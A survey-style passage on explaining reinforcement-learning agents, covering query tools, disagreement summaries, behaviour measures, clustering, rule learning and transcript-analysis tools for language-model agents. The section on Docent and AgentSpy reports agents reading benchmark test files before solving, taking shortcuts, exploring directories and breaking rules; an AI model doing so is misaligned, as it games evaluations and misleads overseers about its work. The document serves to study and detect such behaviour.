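The study's main strength is that the triggers were planted, so the right answer is known, whereas in Frogger the official answer to where the Fear-water agent needed practice was doubtful. But the triggers also suited ASQ-IT, because they consisted of a lane and a relative position, both of which its menus offer. Three of the eight ASQ-IT users suggested other kinds of causes, such as speed or the act of changing lanes. Users could not have queried speed directly if it had been the trigger.

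A simpler method, counting how often a crash followed each combination of lane and relative position, might also have worked, because participants already knew that the collision driver's fault was hitting other cars. Being in lane 2 above another car would probably have stood out. ASQ-IT shows examples without such counts, so its users have to estimate from a few clips how regularly one event follows another.

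### Letting a second agent choose the situations

A user who has no particular question can compare the agent with another one. Amitai and Amir (2022), in *I Don't Think So*, call a situation s a disagreement state if two policies choose different actions there:

π₁(s) ≠ π₂(s)

*Enhancing User Understanding of Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Visual Explanations* (Amitai, 2023) illustrates this with two cars that start from the same position on the highway. One stays in the top lane and the other moves to the bottom lane.

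Most tasks have too many situations to compare them all, so the algorithm looks for disagreements while the agents are running:

1. One agent, the Leader, drives. At every timestep, the program checks which action the other agent, the Disagreer, would have chosen.
2. If the actions differ, the program saves the state of the simulator and lets the Disagreer drive for ten timesteps, or five in Frogger.
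3. The program restores the saved state and the Leader carries on.
4. After ten runs, the agents swap roles, because the Leader determines which situations come up.

This produces more disagreements than anyone could watch, and many make no difference, for instance when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right. Amitai and Amir therefore rank disagreements by how much the outcomes differ. They rescale each agent's Q-values to run from 0 to 1 and take an agent's highest Q in a situation as its rating of that situation. V is the sum of both agents' ratings, and the importance of a disagreement is

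|V(where the Leader ends up) − V(where the Disagreer ends up)|

In this table of invented ratings, the Leader's rating comes first in each sum:

| Disagreement | Leader's outcome | Disagreer's outcome | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| the Disagreer gets stuck in traffic | 0.9 + 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.5 | 0.8 |
| the cars overtake on different sides | 0.8 + 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.7 | 0.1 |
| each agent prefers its own outcome | 0.9 + 0.3 | 0.3 + 0.9 | 0 |

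The last row shows a weakness of the formula. If one driver values speed and the other values distance from other cars, each may rate its own outcome highly and the other's poorly. Their ratings then cancel out, and the summary leaves out the clearest difference between them. The formula favours situations where both agents rate the same outcome as better, so it is better at finding mistakes than differences in aims.

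In the first user study, 74 people compared three Frogger agents with average scores of 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. Some watched disagreement summaries, which show both agents on the same screen, and others watched a separate HIGHLIGHTS summary of each agent. Disagreement summaries led to significantly more correct choices for all three pairs. One clip in the best agent's HIGHLIGHTS summary seems to have misled people because the frog's jumps between logs looked indecisive.

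The second study used three highway drivers, one rewarded for speed and a clear lane ahead, another for keeping its distance from all nearby cars, and a third for speed and staying in the bottom lane. After watching both kinds of summary, 45 people judged which of two drivers showed a given trait more strongly. They did significantly better with disagreement summaries for one of the two pairs, mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS clips of the distance-keeping driver all happened to show it in the bottom lane. For the other pair, they did worse with disagreement summaries on one question, though not significantly. The strong evidence for disagreement summaries therefore comes from the Frogger study, where the agents differed in skill rather than in aims.

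The definition of a disagreement also works poorly when actions come from a continuous range. Two robots hardly ever choose the same speed, so almost every situation would count as a disagreement. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, instead add up the squared differences between two robots' actions throughout a run and between their final states. A search algorithm then controls the simulated people around the robots to maximise this total. With scenarios from the search, 40 participants picked the better robot in 114 of 120 comparisons. With randomly generated scenarios, they did so in 65 of 120, close to guessing. Such a search can create conditions that might never come up in ordinary runs. However, its crowds may move in ways that real crowds seldom do, so the scenarios show that the robots can differ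 but not how often they will.

These methods are used to find differences between agents, but a disagreement could also reveal a condition that changes one agent's behaviour. The collision driver is identical to a normal driver until the trigger occurs. With that normal driver as the Disagreer, the first disagreement in each run would occur at the trigger or soon after it. Someone investigating a real fault rarely has a copy of the agent without the fault for comparison, though an earlier version saved during training might sometimes work.

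### A behaviour as one number for a whole policy

A user who already has a bad habit in mind may want to measure it. Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *BXRL*, short for behaviour-explainable reinforcement learning, define a behaviour measure as any function m that gives each policy one number:

m: Π → ℝ

Π is the set of policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A higher m(π) means that policy π shows the behaviour more strongly.

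One of their examples is tailgating. At each timestep, the driver can go left, right, faster or slower, or make no change. Let D be a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. The tailgating measure is then

m(π) = average over D of (1 − π(slower | o)),

where o is an observation. Suppose D has three observations and a driver slows down with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4. If more training reduces these probabilities to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, it rises to 0.6.

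Confidence, the interestingness measure based on evenness, would show how strongly a driver favours some actions over others, but not which actions it favours. Suppose two drivers are each close behind another car. One slows down with probability 0.9, the other speeds up with probability 0.9, and both divide the remaining probability equally among the other four actions. Confidence is 0.42 for both, but the tailgating measure is 0.10 for the driver that slows down and 0.98 for the one that speeds up.

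A behaviour measure gives one number for the whole policy rather than one per timestep, and it needs no new runs once D exists. An analyst can track tailgating across 100 saved versions of a driver by feeding the same observations to each version, whereas interestingness analysis would require new traces from all 100. The two approaches overlap, since Confidence averaged over a fixed set of observations would also be a behaviour measure. The main difference is that with a behaviour measure, the user chooses the behaviour and the situations.

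The tailgating formula counts every action except slowing down, so a driver that always changes lanes to avoid the car ahead gets the maximum score of 1. Adding up only the probabilities of going faster and making no change would be closer to what most people mean by tailgating.

### The collision measure in HighJax

Rachum and colleagues rewrote the highway simulator as HighJax, which runs faster and makes it possible to calculate how a small change to the driver's network would change m. The driver shares the road with fifty other cars. It gets up to 0.4 points per timestep for speed, up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and −1 for a collision, which ends the run.

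In an example training run, the driver first learned to slow down and keep right. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.37 over the first million timesteps and to 0.85 by 4 million. It then learned to drive faster and began to crash more often, because the extra reward for speed outweighed the reward lost to collisions.

To measure this behaviour, the researchers picked six observations from training, each two timesteps before a crash. The driver went left in two of them, went right in two and sped up in two. The collision measure is the average probability, across the six observations, that a policy repeats the driver's original action.

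This score differs from a crash rate, which depends on what happens on the road and can only be measured in runs. A driver could learn to handle the six chosen moments and score close to 0 while still crashing elsewhere. Rachum and colleagues warn that a trained policy may act arbitrarily in situations it no longer visits, so a high score may reflect dangers that the driver never gets into. They also point out that overtaking takes several actions at different times, which a simple average over single observations can't capture.

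BXRL formulates the problem but doesn't implement an explanation method. A behaviour measure quantifies a habit but doesn't explain it. The researchers discuss how three existing methods could be adapted to find which training experiences raised m, which parts of the observation contribute to it, and the smallest policy change that would bring it to a chosen level. They leave building and testing these adaptations to future work. For the method that examines parts of the observation, they estimate that exact calculation is practical for up to about 20 features, because the amount of computation doubles with each one. A HighJax observation is above that limit, with 25 numbers and therefore 2²⁵, or about 34 million, combinations.

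Even without an explanation method, one kind of behaviour measure can test a suspected condition. It compares the probability of an action a in two situations:

m(π) = π(a | o₁) − π(a | o₂)

For the courier robot in cell 2, let a be going east, o₁ the situation with the door open and o₂ the situation with it shut. For the undecided robot, the difference is 0.97 − 0.25 = 0.72, so the door clearly affects its behaviour. For the robot that pushes at the shut door, it is 0.97 − 0.97 = 0. This exposes the fault that most interestingness measures missed, since a robot ought to react to a shut door, but the analyst must already suspect that the door matters to make this comparison.

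### The price of asking

People who search with queries find only what they think to ask about. While testing their ideas about the collision driver, ASQ-IT users submitted 6.4 queries on average, out of the 30,000 that the menus allow. They already knew what the fault was, because they had just watched two clips of it. Someone who receives an unfamiliar agent doesn't know what fault to look for, and if their queries reveal nothing wrong, that may only be because none of them concerned the fault.

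A fixed measure can reveal behaviour that nobody expected. In StarCraft II, a sudden drop in Confidence led Sequeira and colleagues to a moment when the agent's aircraft turned away from the command centre. A user would probably not have thought to ask for clips of that. But fixed measures also miss things, as with the confident robot at the shut door, and they give the analyst no direct way to test a guess about the cause.

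Amitai and colleagues consider using a language model to translate questions typed in ordinary language into queries, although they worry that people might do worse without the limits that menus impose. *TalkToAgent* (2025) tested a similar step for an agent that controls a system of liquid tanks. The best of four language models matched 97.5% of questions to the right kind of explanation when it had examples to follow, and the weakest matched 85.0% without examples. Such a system makes questions easier to express, but the user still has to think of them.

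It would make sense to find odd behaviour with fixed measures and then investigate it with queries. Amitai and colleagues suggest that users start with HIGHLIGHTS for a general impression of an agent, then move on to ASQ-IT. They did not test this combination, but their results slightly support it, because HIGHLIGHTS users more often suggested the right trigger at first and ASQ-IT users were better at testing their suggestions.

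Amitai and colleagues want ASQ-IT users to be able to ask for abstract qualities such as "risky" behaviour. An interestingness measure with a threshold would make a suitable predicate, because it is either true or false of each frame. A user who doesn't know what causes Confidence to drop could then ask for clips that start with it above 0.5 and end with it below −0.5, and look for what the clips have in common. ASQ-IT would then need the agent's action probabilities as well as recordings of the road, so it would no longer work for an agent whose internals are inaccessible.

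## Other ways to find behaviours and their conditions

Unlike ASQ-IT, several other methods look for patterns without needing a question from the user, and they don't use the seven interestingness measures either. They start from different data:

| Starting point | Data the method needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| network activations | the output of every neuron at every timestep | groups of runs that share a strategy |
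| recorded trajectories | situations and actions | a behaviour label for each stretch of a run |
| logical rules | situations and actions, and a vocabulary for describing them | if-then rules |
| written summaries | situations and actions turned into sentences | a short text about the agent |

### Strategies in a pursuit agent's activations

A neural network passes its inputs through layers of units called neurons, each of which outputs a number called its activation. Sequeira and Gervasio's measures use only the final outputs of an agent's networks. *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems through Behavior Introspection* (Allen, 2021) also uses activations from the layers between input and output. The DARPA programme that funded the SRI work also funded this University of Maryland dissertation.

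Allen's agent chases a moving target across a flat area and has only noisy measurements of the target's position. The two start at random places, and the target's top speed varies from game to game, often exceeding the agent's own. The agent wins by getting close enough to the target. It loses if the target gets more than 1,200 metres away, or if 500 timesteps pass without a capture. The analysis works as follows:

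1. Record the activations of 702 neurons (700 in the hidden layers and two that output the action) over 500 timesteps. This gives 351,000 numbers per game.
2. Turn each game into a point on a two-dimensional map using UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar games close together.
3. Divide the points into 13 groups with k-means, which places 13 centres and assigns each point to the nearest one.
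4. Watch games from each group and name the strategy they share.

In three of the 13 groups, the agent won every game. In one of these, it approaches the target head-on. In another, it closes in at a right angle to the target's path and then turns about 90 degrees towards it. Allen also coloured the map by starting conditions. When the target got away, the agent had typically started behind it, far from it and at a speed disadvantage. The game sets these conditions at random, so they are plausible causes of the losses rather than consequences of how the agent played.

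The groups divide neatly into winning and losing ones partly because of how Allen chose the number of groups. A standard test allowed anything from nine to 14, and Allen picked 13 because the outcomes within each group were then the least mixed.

This method works for an agent whose Confidence is undefined. Allen's policy outputs one steering command without probabilities, so it has no entropy to measure. Activations may also differ between two games where the agent steers the same way. To test whether activations add information beyond the actions, Allen made a second map from the actions alone. Wins and losses looked more mixed on it than on the activation map. Allen concluded that the agent's "thought processes" reveal more about its performance than its actions do.

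A simpler explanation is that activations can reveal how far apart the players are, which decides the game. The hidden layers are computed from inputs that include both players' estimated positions, whereas steering commands do not contain this information directly. A third map, made from the inputs alone, would show whether the activations add anything beyond the inputs.

### Machine commitment

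Allen also wanted to measure whether the agent sticks to a strategy, expecting indecision to lead to worse results. The measure, machine commitment, treats each neuron's activations over a game as a set of probabilities and computes their entropy. It then adds up the entropies of all 702 neurons and reverses the sign, so that lower entropy means higher commitment.

Commitment was significantly higher in games the agent won than in games where it ran out of time (p = 0.001) or let the target escape (p = 0.00000002). The agent won every game with a commitment above −342.

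However, the formula does not measure indecision. The software function that Allen used first rescales the activations so that they add up to 1. Here is the entropy, with natural logarithms, of a neuron over four timesteps:

| Activations | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.39 |
| 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.69 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.69 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

A neuron that stays on has the highest entropy and so counts as the least committed. The formula ignores the order of the values, so a neuron that flickers gets the same score as one that switches off once. For the same reason, it can't distinguish a regular cycle from the same values in random order, although Allen preferred entropy to the standard deviation because it was supposed to rate regular cycles as more committed than random changes.

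Game length also affects commitment. A neuron that stays on has an entropy of 4.61 over 100 timesteps and 6.21 over 500. With 60 such neurons and no others active, commitment would be −276 in the short game and −373 in the long one, on opposite sides of Allen's threshold. A capture ends the game early, while a game that runs out of time always lasts 500 timesteps, so length alone could explain much of the difference between those two outcomes. Comparing only games of similar length, or dividing each neuron's entropy by its maximum for that length, would fix this.

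Commitment wasn't consistently related to success across strategies either. The agent won every game in one group, despite low commitment and jagged paths. Another group had high commitment but many losses, because the agent drove in a straight line after targets it couldn't catch.

The strategy groups are the more useful part of this work. A team led by Allen later applied the same kind of grouping to a network that detects obstacles in images, and people could interpret nine of the 11 resulting groups.

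### Behaviours within recorded runs

Activations are available only to someone with access to the network. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* finds behaviours in recordings that contain only situations and actions. The recordings may also come from several agents. The method has four steps:

1. A neural network reads a sequence of situations and actions and turns each timestep into a list of numbers, using only that timestep and earlier ones.
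2. It replaces each list with the most similar entry in a fixed codebook of 16 or 128 entries. A second network has to predict the next situations from these codes, so training favours codes that capture what is about to happen.
3. A clustering algorithm groups the codes into behaviours, based on how often one code follows another and how similar they are.
4. For each behaviour, a separate model learns to imitate the actions in the matching stretches of the recordings. To explain a new action, the method finds the model whose prediction comes closest to it.

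Suppose an agent applies forces of 0.5 and 0.2 to two joints. In the same situation, the "running" model predicts 0.4 and 0.2, and the "leaping" model predicts 0.1 and 0.6. The average squared errors are 0.005 and 0.16, so the method attributes the action to running.

The researchers tested the method on a simulated running robot, the Atari submarine game Seaquest and a small grid world with lava and two goals. It found 10 behaviours in each of the first two and 12 in the grid world. Some have clear meanings, such as filling up with oxygen in Seaquest, crossing lava and getting stuck at a wall. But seven of the 12 grid-world behaviours have labels that refer to exploration or to a transition. The researchers attribute the many exploration behaviours to the recorded agents being only partly trained.

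An analyst could use the labels to search for conditions, for instance by counting how often each behaviour comes before the one labelled "agent killed". Interestingness measures can flag a moment just before a death, but they don't identify the manoeuvre under way. The labels don't require value estimates or action probabilities, but step 4 requires the action of the policy it explains and, in games with a fixed set of actions, the policy's action probabilities.

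There are two problems with the clustering. The paper gives the strength of the link between two codes as

link = (how often one follows the other) + λ × (squared distance between them),

where λ sets the weight of the second term. The second term is supposed to keep similar codes together, but as printed it does the opposite. If λ is 0.4 and two pairs of codes follow each other equally often, with a frequency of 0.2, a pair with a squared distance of 0.1 has a link of 0.24 and a pair with a squared distance of 2 has a link of 1.0. The algorithm tries not to cut strong links, so it would tend to keep the dissimilar pair together. This may be only a misprint. The other problem is that the grid world had just 16 codes for 12 behaviours, so at least eight of the behaviours can contain no more than one code. In that task, the clustering step did very little.

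The evidence for the attributions is also thin. The paper reports high accuracy but gives only examples, not a number, and it has no user study. The attributions are also meant to show where a policy learned a decision, which similarity can't establish. One test would be to remove all the stretches of one behaviour from the recordings, retrain the policy and check whether the actions attributed to that behaviour disappear.

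### Rules that name a condition

Methods that learn rules put the condition into words, whereas with all the methods so far a person has to work out what the runs in a group have in common. In their companion paper on StarCraft II, Sequeira and colleagues searched each cluster of traces for statements that the agent keeps doing something under some condition, or that it keeps doing something until it reaches a goal. "Keeps doing" can mean at least 70% of the time, because an agent that chooses its actions partly at random would hardly ever satisfy a stricter statement.

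Many such statements are true but uninformative, so the method compares each one with the traces of an agent that acts at random. If a statement holds in a share p of the cluster's traces and a smaller share q of the random agent's, its score is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

With natural logarithms, a statement that is true of 90% of the cluster's traces and 30% of the random agent's traces gets a score of 0.79. A statement that is true of all the cluster's traces and 95% of the random agent's traces gets only 0.05.

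The researchers could check the results for their hand-written program because they knew its rules. In one cluster, for example, its units mostly stood still. The method linked this to the absence of a Starport and the presence of defenders at the command centre, which agrees with the program's rules. The check was easier than a real investigation, though, because those same rules had helped the researchers choose the 51 features that the statements could mention.

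Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, let a program build the rules from smaller pieces. The user supplies predicates for describing situations, and the program looks for the shortest set of rules that reproduces the recorded actions. In their main example, two agents fetch requested shelves in a simulated warehouse. Each agent sees only three cells in every direction. The rules learned for one of them include these:

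- go forward if you are carrying nothing and there is a requested shelf at most one cell to the north
- turn right if you are carrying a requested shelf and there is a delivery point to the east
- go forward if you are carrying a requested shelf and can see the other agent to the east

The first two make sense as parts of a delivery strategy. The third is harder to understand and may only reflect a coincidence in the recordings. A rule describes when the agent acted in a certain way, but not necessarily why.

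To judge how well the rules describe an agent, Veronese and colleagues use the activation rate. For each action, this is

activation rate = (times the agent took the action and the rules implied it) / (times the agent took the action).

In the warehouse, the activation rate, or the share of the agents' actions that the rules together accounted for, rose from about 8% early in training to almost 30% at the end. The rules described when the agents load a shelf much better than how they move, probably because there are many ways to get to a shelf but only one way to pick it up. The rate for loading also stayed fairly high when the researchers applied the rules to runs in larger warehouses, while the rates for the other actions dropped.

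A high activation rate is not enough to show that a rule is good. A rule that recommended going forward in every situation would have a rate of 100% for that action, because the formula doesn't count the times when the agent does something other than what the rule recommends. The learning program discourages such rules, since it also favours rules that exclude the actions the agent did not take. Also reporting the share of a rule's recommendations that the agent followed would make the score much easier to trust.

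To find out which conditions matter, Veronese and colleagues randomly changed one kind of fact at a time, for instance from carrying a requested shelf to carrying an unrequested one, and recomputed the activation rate. The rate fell most when they changed what the agent was carrying or where it saw requested shelves, while changing the other agent's position had the least effect. This tests the rules and not the network, so it shows which facts the description depends on.

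Rules can also expose a missing condition, for instance in the courier robot that pushes confidently at a shut door. For a competent robot, a rule learner should find "in cell 2, go east if the door is open". For the pushing robot, the shortest accurate rule is "in cell 2, go east", which shows that the robot ignores the door. But a rule can mention the door only if the user included it among the predicates, as with the menus of ASQ-IT.

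### Summaries written by a language model

Long lists of rules can be tedious to read. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) instead uses a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, to describe an agent's policy in ordinary prose. A simple program first turns each observation and action into a sentence. The model then receives the sentences from 50 runs, a description of the task and instructions to look for patterns, and writes ten summaries. To choose one, the method converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averages the lists and ranks the summaries by their distance from the average. It takes the fifth closest, because those nearest the average tended to be vague and those furthest away too specific.

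The researchers tested the method on seven agents in five small grid-world tasks. Three of the agents had to unlock a door. One could see everything in front of it, another could see only a 3 × 3 area, and the third acted at random. According to its summary, the agent with the 3 × 3 view follows the wall on its right, going forward until something blocks its way and then turning. None of the interestingness measures could identify a strategy like this. According to another summary, an agent that had to dodge moving balls generally did this well, but took unnecessary turns when the balls were close together.

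Six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning watched about two minutes of video of each agent they were assigned and wrote their own summaries. The language model's summaries covered 81% of the students' points, with partial matches counting half. The students then judged the points in the model's summaries that they had not made themselves, and by the same scoring, 82% of everything in those summaries was right. For example, all of the students rejected the claim that an agent frequently checks for walls. The students had seen much less of the agents' behaviour than the language model had, so they may have rejected some correct statements about rare events. They may also have accepted plausible statements that the video couldn't confirm.

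In a user study, 192 participants compared the written summaries with clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. They rated the written summaries higher on every question about quality, and 75.5% thought them better for understanding the agent's overall behaviour. Participants also had to identify which of three short videos showed the agent described by a summary. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between text and clips for any of the three agents, although those who read the text about the short-sighted agent were significantly more confident in their answers. As in the comparison by Towers and colleagues, participants' preference for an explanation was weak evidence that it helped them.

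Picking out an agent also doesn't require knowing when it fails. The faulty drivers from the ASQ-IT study would be a better test, because the triggers of their faults are known. Admoni and colleagues could give the language model recordings of the driver that starts hitting other cars and check whether the summary includes the lane and relative position that trigger the collisions. The result would depend heavily on the program that writes the sentences, because if that program left out the lane, the language model could not discover that the lane matters.

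### Searching the transcripts of language-model agents

Many current agents are language models that complete tasks by running commands, reading files and using other tools. Their traces are text transcripts of everything the model wrote and received, but their length makes them hard to analyse. A single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), according to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

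Transluce, a research organisation, built Docent to make such transcripts easier to analyse. *Introducing Docent* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) says the tool is meant to find broken tasks, faults in the software around the model, unexpected behaviours and an agent's weaknesses. A user can ask a broad question, such as why an agent fails on a benchmark, or write a rubric that defines a behaviour such as cheating. A language model then applies the rubric to each transcript. The rubric serves the same purpose as the behaviour measures in BXRL, but defines the behaviour in words instead of a formula. Docent can also search runs by meaning and group the results. A newer version, described in Transluce's *Docent Agent*, can compare two versions of a model, find where one got worse and cite the runs behind each claim in its report.

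Other researchers have since used Docent. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), a project that compares agents across many benchmarks, applied it to tests of web research, scientific programming and reproducing published results. Agents often took shortcuts, and some made errors that would have been catastrophic in real use. Accuracy scores had not revealed either problem. The project also found a major bug in the software that connected a model to another benchmark, but only after the evaluations had finished, so it had to exclude those results. The researchers checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand, which shows how many flags were false alarms but not how many problems Docent missed.

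*Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) comes closest to the trace clustering used for StarCraft II and Breakout. It used Docent to group the transcripts of 896 agents in a simulated social network. Well-behaved agents often fell into a cluster named "Compliant Product Marketing", while misbehaving agents broke the rules in many different ways. An agent could belong to several clusters, which suits long transcripts better than assigning each trace to one cluster, as Sequeira and colleagues did. The clusters also came with names, whereas people had to watch videos to describe the StarCraft II clusters.

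*AgentSpy* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same task and flags activity unrelated to it. Two people examined the runs and found that agents had explored the computer's directories in five tasks. In six others, all with the same model, an agent had read the benchmark's test files. In one of those runs, the agent read them before writing its solution, and a pass rate would count that run as a success. The tool also gives repeated runs of one task a higher similarity score than sets that include a run of a different task. This is a fairly easy test, because finding where behaviour varies would require the tool to distinguish different ways of doing the same task.

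The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also uses language models to look for cheating in its evaluations, as it reports in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

These tools can recognise what an agent is doing, such as reading a test file, which no measure of certainty or value could do. But *Transect* (2026), which presents a tool that links each statement in a report to its source in the transcript, warns that analysis by language models leaves researchers free to choose the model, the question and the categories, and that with enough attempts they may find a pattern that would not appear in new runs. The paper applies the same caution to its own example, an agent that began with a long stretch of practical work and proposed few hypotheses. It describes what happened without claiming to have found the cause.

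### Whether the measures carry over to language models

It is unclear whether anyone has applied the interestingness measures to language-model agents. Confidence would be the easiest to compute, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. But most choices between tokens are about wording. If a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens is equally likely to start a sentence with "I" or "Now", its entropy is 1 bit out of a maximum of 16.6, so evenness is 0.06 and Confidence is 0.88. Confidence would be just as high if the model were equally likely to write "delete" or "keep" in a command about a user's file, even though it would then be undecided about what to do with the file.

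Value, Goal Conduciveness and Incongruity require an estimate of future reward, which a language model doesn't normally output. A separate model would have to learn to predict, from an unfinished transcript, whether the agent will succeed.

A better version of Confidence would measure uncertainty about actions instead of words. An analyst could stop the agent at one point in a transcript, let it continue from there 20 times and compare the commands it runs next. If it runs the same program all 20 times, the evenness of its actions is 0, however much the wording varies. If it deletes the file in ten continuations and keeps it in the other ten, the evenness between those two actions is 1. This would take 20 times as much computation at each point, so it would make sense only at points already picked out by a search that needs less computation.

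## Why it is hard to choose the measures

In the 1990s, researchers who searched shop records for buying patterns had to decide which of thousands of patterns deserved a person's attention. They proposed more than 20 formulas for ranking the patterns, but different formulas often gave different rankings. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* takes the term "interestingness" from this work. Anyone who chooses measures for an agent faces the same problem, along with others that don't arise with shop records.

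### Three rules and three rankings

An association rule states that customers who buy one thing tend to buy another. Three common measures rank such rules. Support is the share of all purchases that include both items. Confidence is the share of purchases with the first item that also include the second, and has nothing to do with the agent measure of the same name. Lift compares how often the items occur together with how often they would if customers chose them independently:

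lift = P(A and B) / (P(A) × P(B))

Lift is 1 for independent items and higher for items that go together. Suppose a shop has records of 1,000 purchases:

| Rule | Purchases with first item | With second item | With both | Support | Confidence | Lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta, then bread | 400 | 800 | 300 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| jam, then bread | 100 | 800 | 95 | 0.095 | 0.95 | 1.19 |
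| saffron, then rice | 10 | 50 | 5 | 0.005 | 0.50 | 10 |

For jam and bread, lift is 0.095 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 1.19, so jam buyers buy bread 19% more often than customers in general. Each measure ranks a different rule first. Pasta and bread have the highest support only because both are common, and pasta buyers are slightly less likely than others to buy bread. Saffron and rice have by far the highest lift, but that figure is based on only five purchases.

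Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2002) compared 21 such measures and found that each has properties that suit some applications but not others. People rarely know which one is best for a given application. Their later paper, *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, says that practitioners also tend to apply a measure without realising that a better one may exist.

Tan, Kumar and Srivastava (2004), in *Selecting the right objective measure for association analysis*, describe two situations in which many measures agree. One is when the analyst first discards patterns with low support. If the shop drops every rule with a support below 0.01, saffron disappears, and confidence and lift both put jam ahead of pasta. Discarding rare moments in an agent's behaviour might also make the measures agree more often, but it doesn't suit agents very well because the agent may fail in one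 of those moments.

They also propose having an expert rank a small set of patterns, selected by an algorithm, and adopting the measure whose ranking is closest to the expert's. The same procedure would be easy to apply to agents. Suppose an operator ranks four clips A, B, C, D, one measure ranks them A, B, D, C and another ranks them D, C, B, A. The first measure matches the operator's order for five of the six pairs and the second for none, so the analyst would adopt the first. But the operator can only rank clips by what already seems important, so the chosen measure may not be the one that exposes a fault nobody has thought of.

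Support, confidence and lift are objective measures, because anyone with the same records gets the same numbers. In the mid-1990s, Abraham Silberschatz and Alexander Tuzhilin contrasted them with subjective measures, which also depend on the user. A pattern may interest someone because it contradicts what they believed or because they can act on it. A grocer who put saffron next to the rice learns little from a lift of 10 between the two. By this definition, all seven measures for neural-network agents are objective, because none depends on the user.

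### When the agent's estimates are wrong

A shop's records show what customers bought. Most interestingness measures for agents, by contrast, depend on the agent's own estimates, and some algorithms make these systematically too high. The Frogger agents learned by Q-learning, which Saulières summarises in this update rule:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α(r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a))

Here α is the learning rate, s′ is the next situation, and the maximum is over all the actions a′ available there. Taking the maximum tends to give too high a value when the estimates contain errors. Suppose two actions are each worth 5, but each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The higher estimate is 6 three times out of four and 4 otherwise, so it averages 5.5. With four such actions it averages 5.88. The update then carries the excess into the estimates for the situations that lead there. Newer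 algorithms are designed to limit this. The one that improved the hopping robot's policy trains two Q networks and uses the lower estimate, which can make the result too low instead.

An error of this kind would hardly show in the measures if it were the same everywhere. Suppose every estimate is 50 points too high. Value doesn't change, because it depends only on where V lies between its lowest and highest levels. Incongruity, before scaling, is lower by (1 − γ) × 50 at each timestep, which is only 0.5 points if γ is 0.99.

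The best remedy is to compare the estimates with what happened. A finished trace contains every reward, so the analyst can calculate the return that followed each timestep, discounted in the same way as V, and subtract it from V. For the courier robot that pushes confidently at a shut door, V is 8 and the return is 0. Most of the seven measures miss this robot, but a gap of 8 would stand out in a task whose only reward is 10. Sequeira and Gervasio ruled out later rewards to allow live warnings, but later rewards are available to an analyst who studies finished traces.

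The analyst has to compare the agent's estimated return with its actual return run by run. Suppose a robot can't observe the door, which is open on half of the runs. From cell 2, it collects a discounted return of 8.1 when the door is open and 0 when it is shut, and it correctly estimates the average, 4.05. The mean gap (estimate minus return) is 0, so the estimates look perfect. In individual runs, however, the gap is −4.05 with the door open and +4.05 with it shut, so grouping runs by their gaps would help the analyst identify the door as the cause. In tasks with more randomness, a single return is less informative, and the analyst would need many similar runs. A time limit also cuts off later rewards that the agent may have expected.

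Checking the action probabilities is harder. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days when they forecast a 70% chance of rain. If a policy goes east with probability 0.7, that number is the chance that it goes east, not the chance that east is the right action. Towers and colleagues also point out that reinforcement learning lacks the labelled correct answers that make calibration checks possible elsewhere.

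An analyst with a simulator can do something similar by saving a situation, trying each action several times, letting the policy continue from there and comparing the returns. If the agent almost always chooses an action that earns less than another, it is confidently mistaken. With four actions and 20 runs of each, this takes 80 runs per situation, so the analyst can test only a sample. The sample should include situations chosen at random, because confident mistakes may not look unusual on any measure. The test would still miss the pushing robot, because the detour around the door takes a dozen correct moves in a row and the robot would go back to pushing after one experimental step south.

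### Comparing agents on different scales

Even correct estimates are hard to compare between agents, because Value rescales each agent's own range to run from −1 to 1. Lift, a data-mining measure, has a similar problem because its possible range depends on how common the items are. If 80% of baskets contain bread, the lift of jam and bread can't exceed 1.25, even if every jam buyer also buys bread, whereas rarer items such as saffron and rice could reach 20.

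*Standardizing Interestingness Measures* proposes adjusting measures for their ranges. *Standardizing Interestingness Measures* (2013) derives such versions of three measures and argues that they give more insight than the raw values and may even change how researchers see their data. A simple version for lift, with 0 for the lowest possible value and 1 for the highest, shows how much can change:

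| Rule | Lowest possible lift | Highest possible lift | Lift | Standardised lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta, then bread | 0.63 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.50 |
| jam, then bread | 0 | 1.25 | 1.19 | 0.95 |
| saffron, then rice | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.50 |

Jam moves from second place to first, and saffron ties with pasta. But standardised lift has no fixed value for independence, which ordinary lift always marks with a 1. A standardised lift of 0.50 describes both a pair that occurs together less often than chance would predict and a pair that occurs together ten times as often as chance would predict.

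The limits for lift follow from arithmetic, so two analysts with the same records will agree on them, but the limits for Value depend on which traces the analyst recorded. If one courier robot's estimates range from 0.4 to 10 and a weaker robot's range from 0 to 2, an estimate of 2 gives the first robot a Value of −0.67 and the second a Value of 1.

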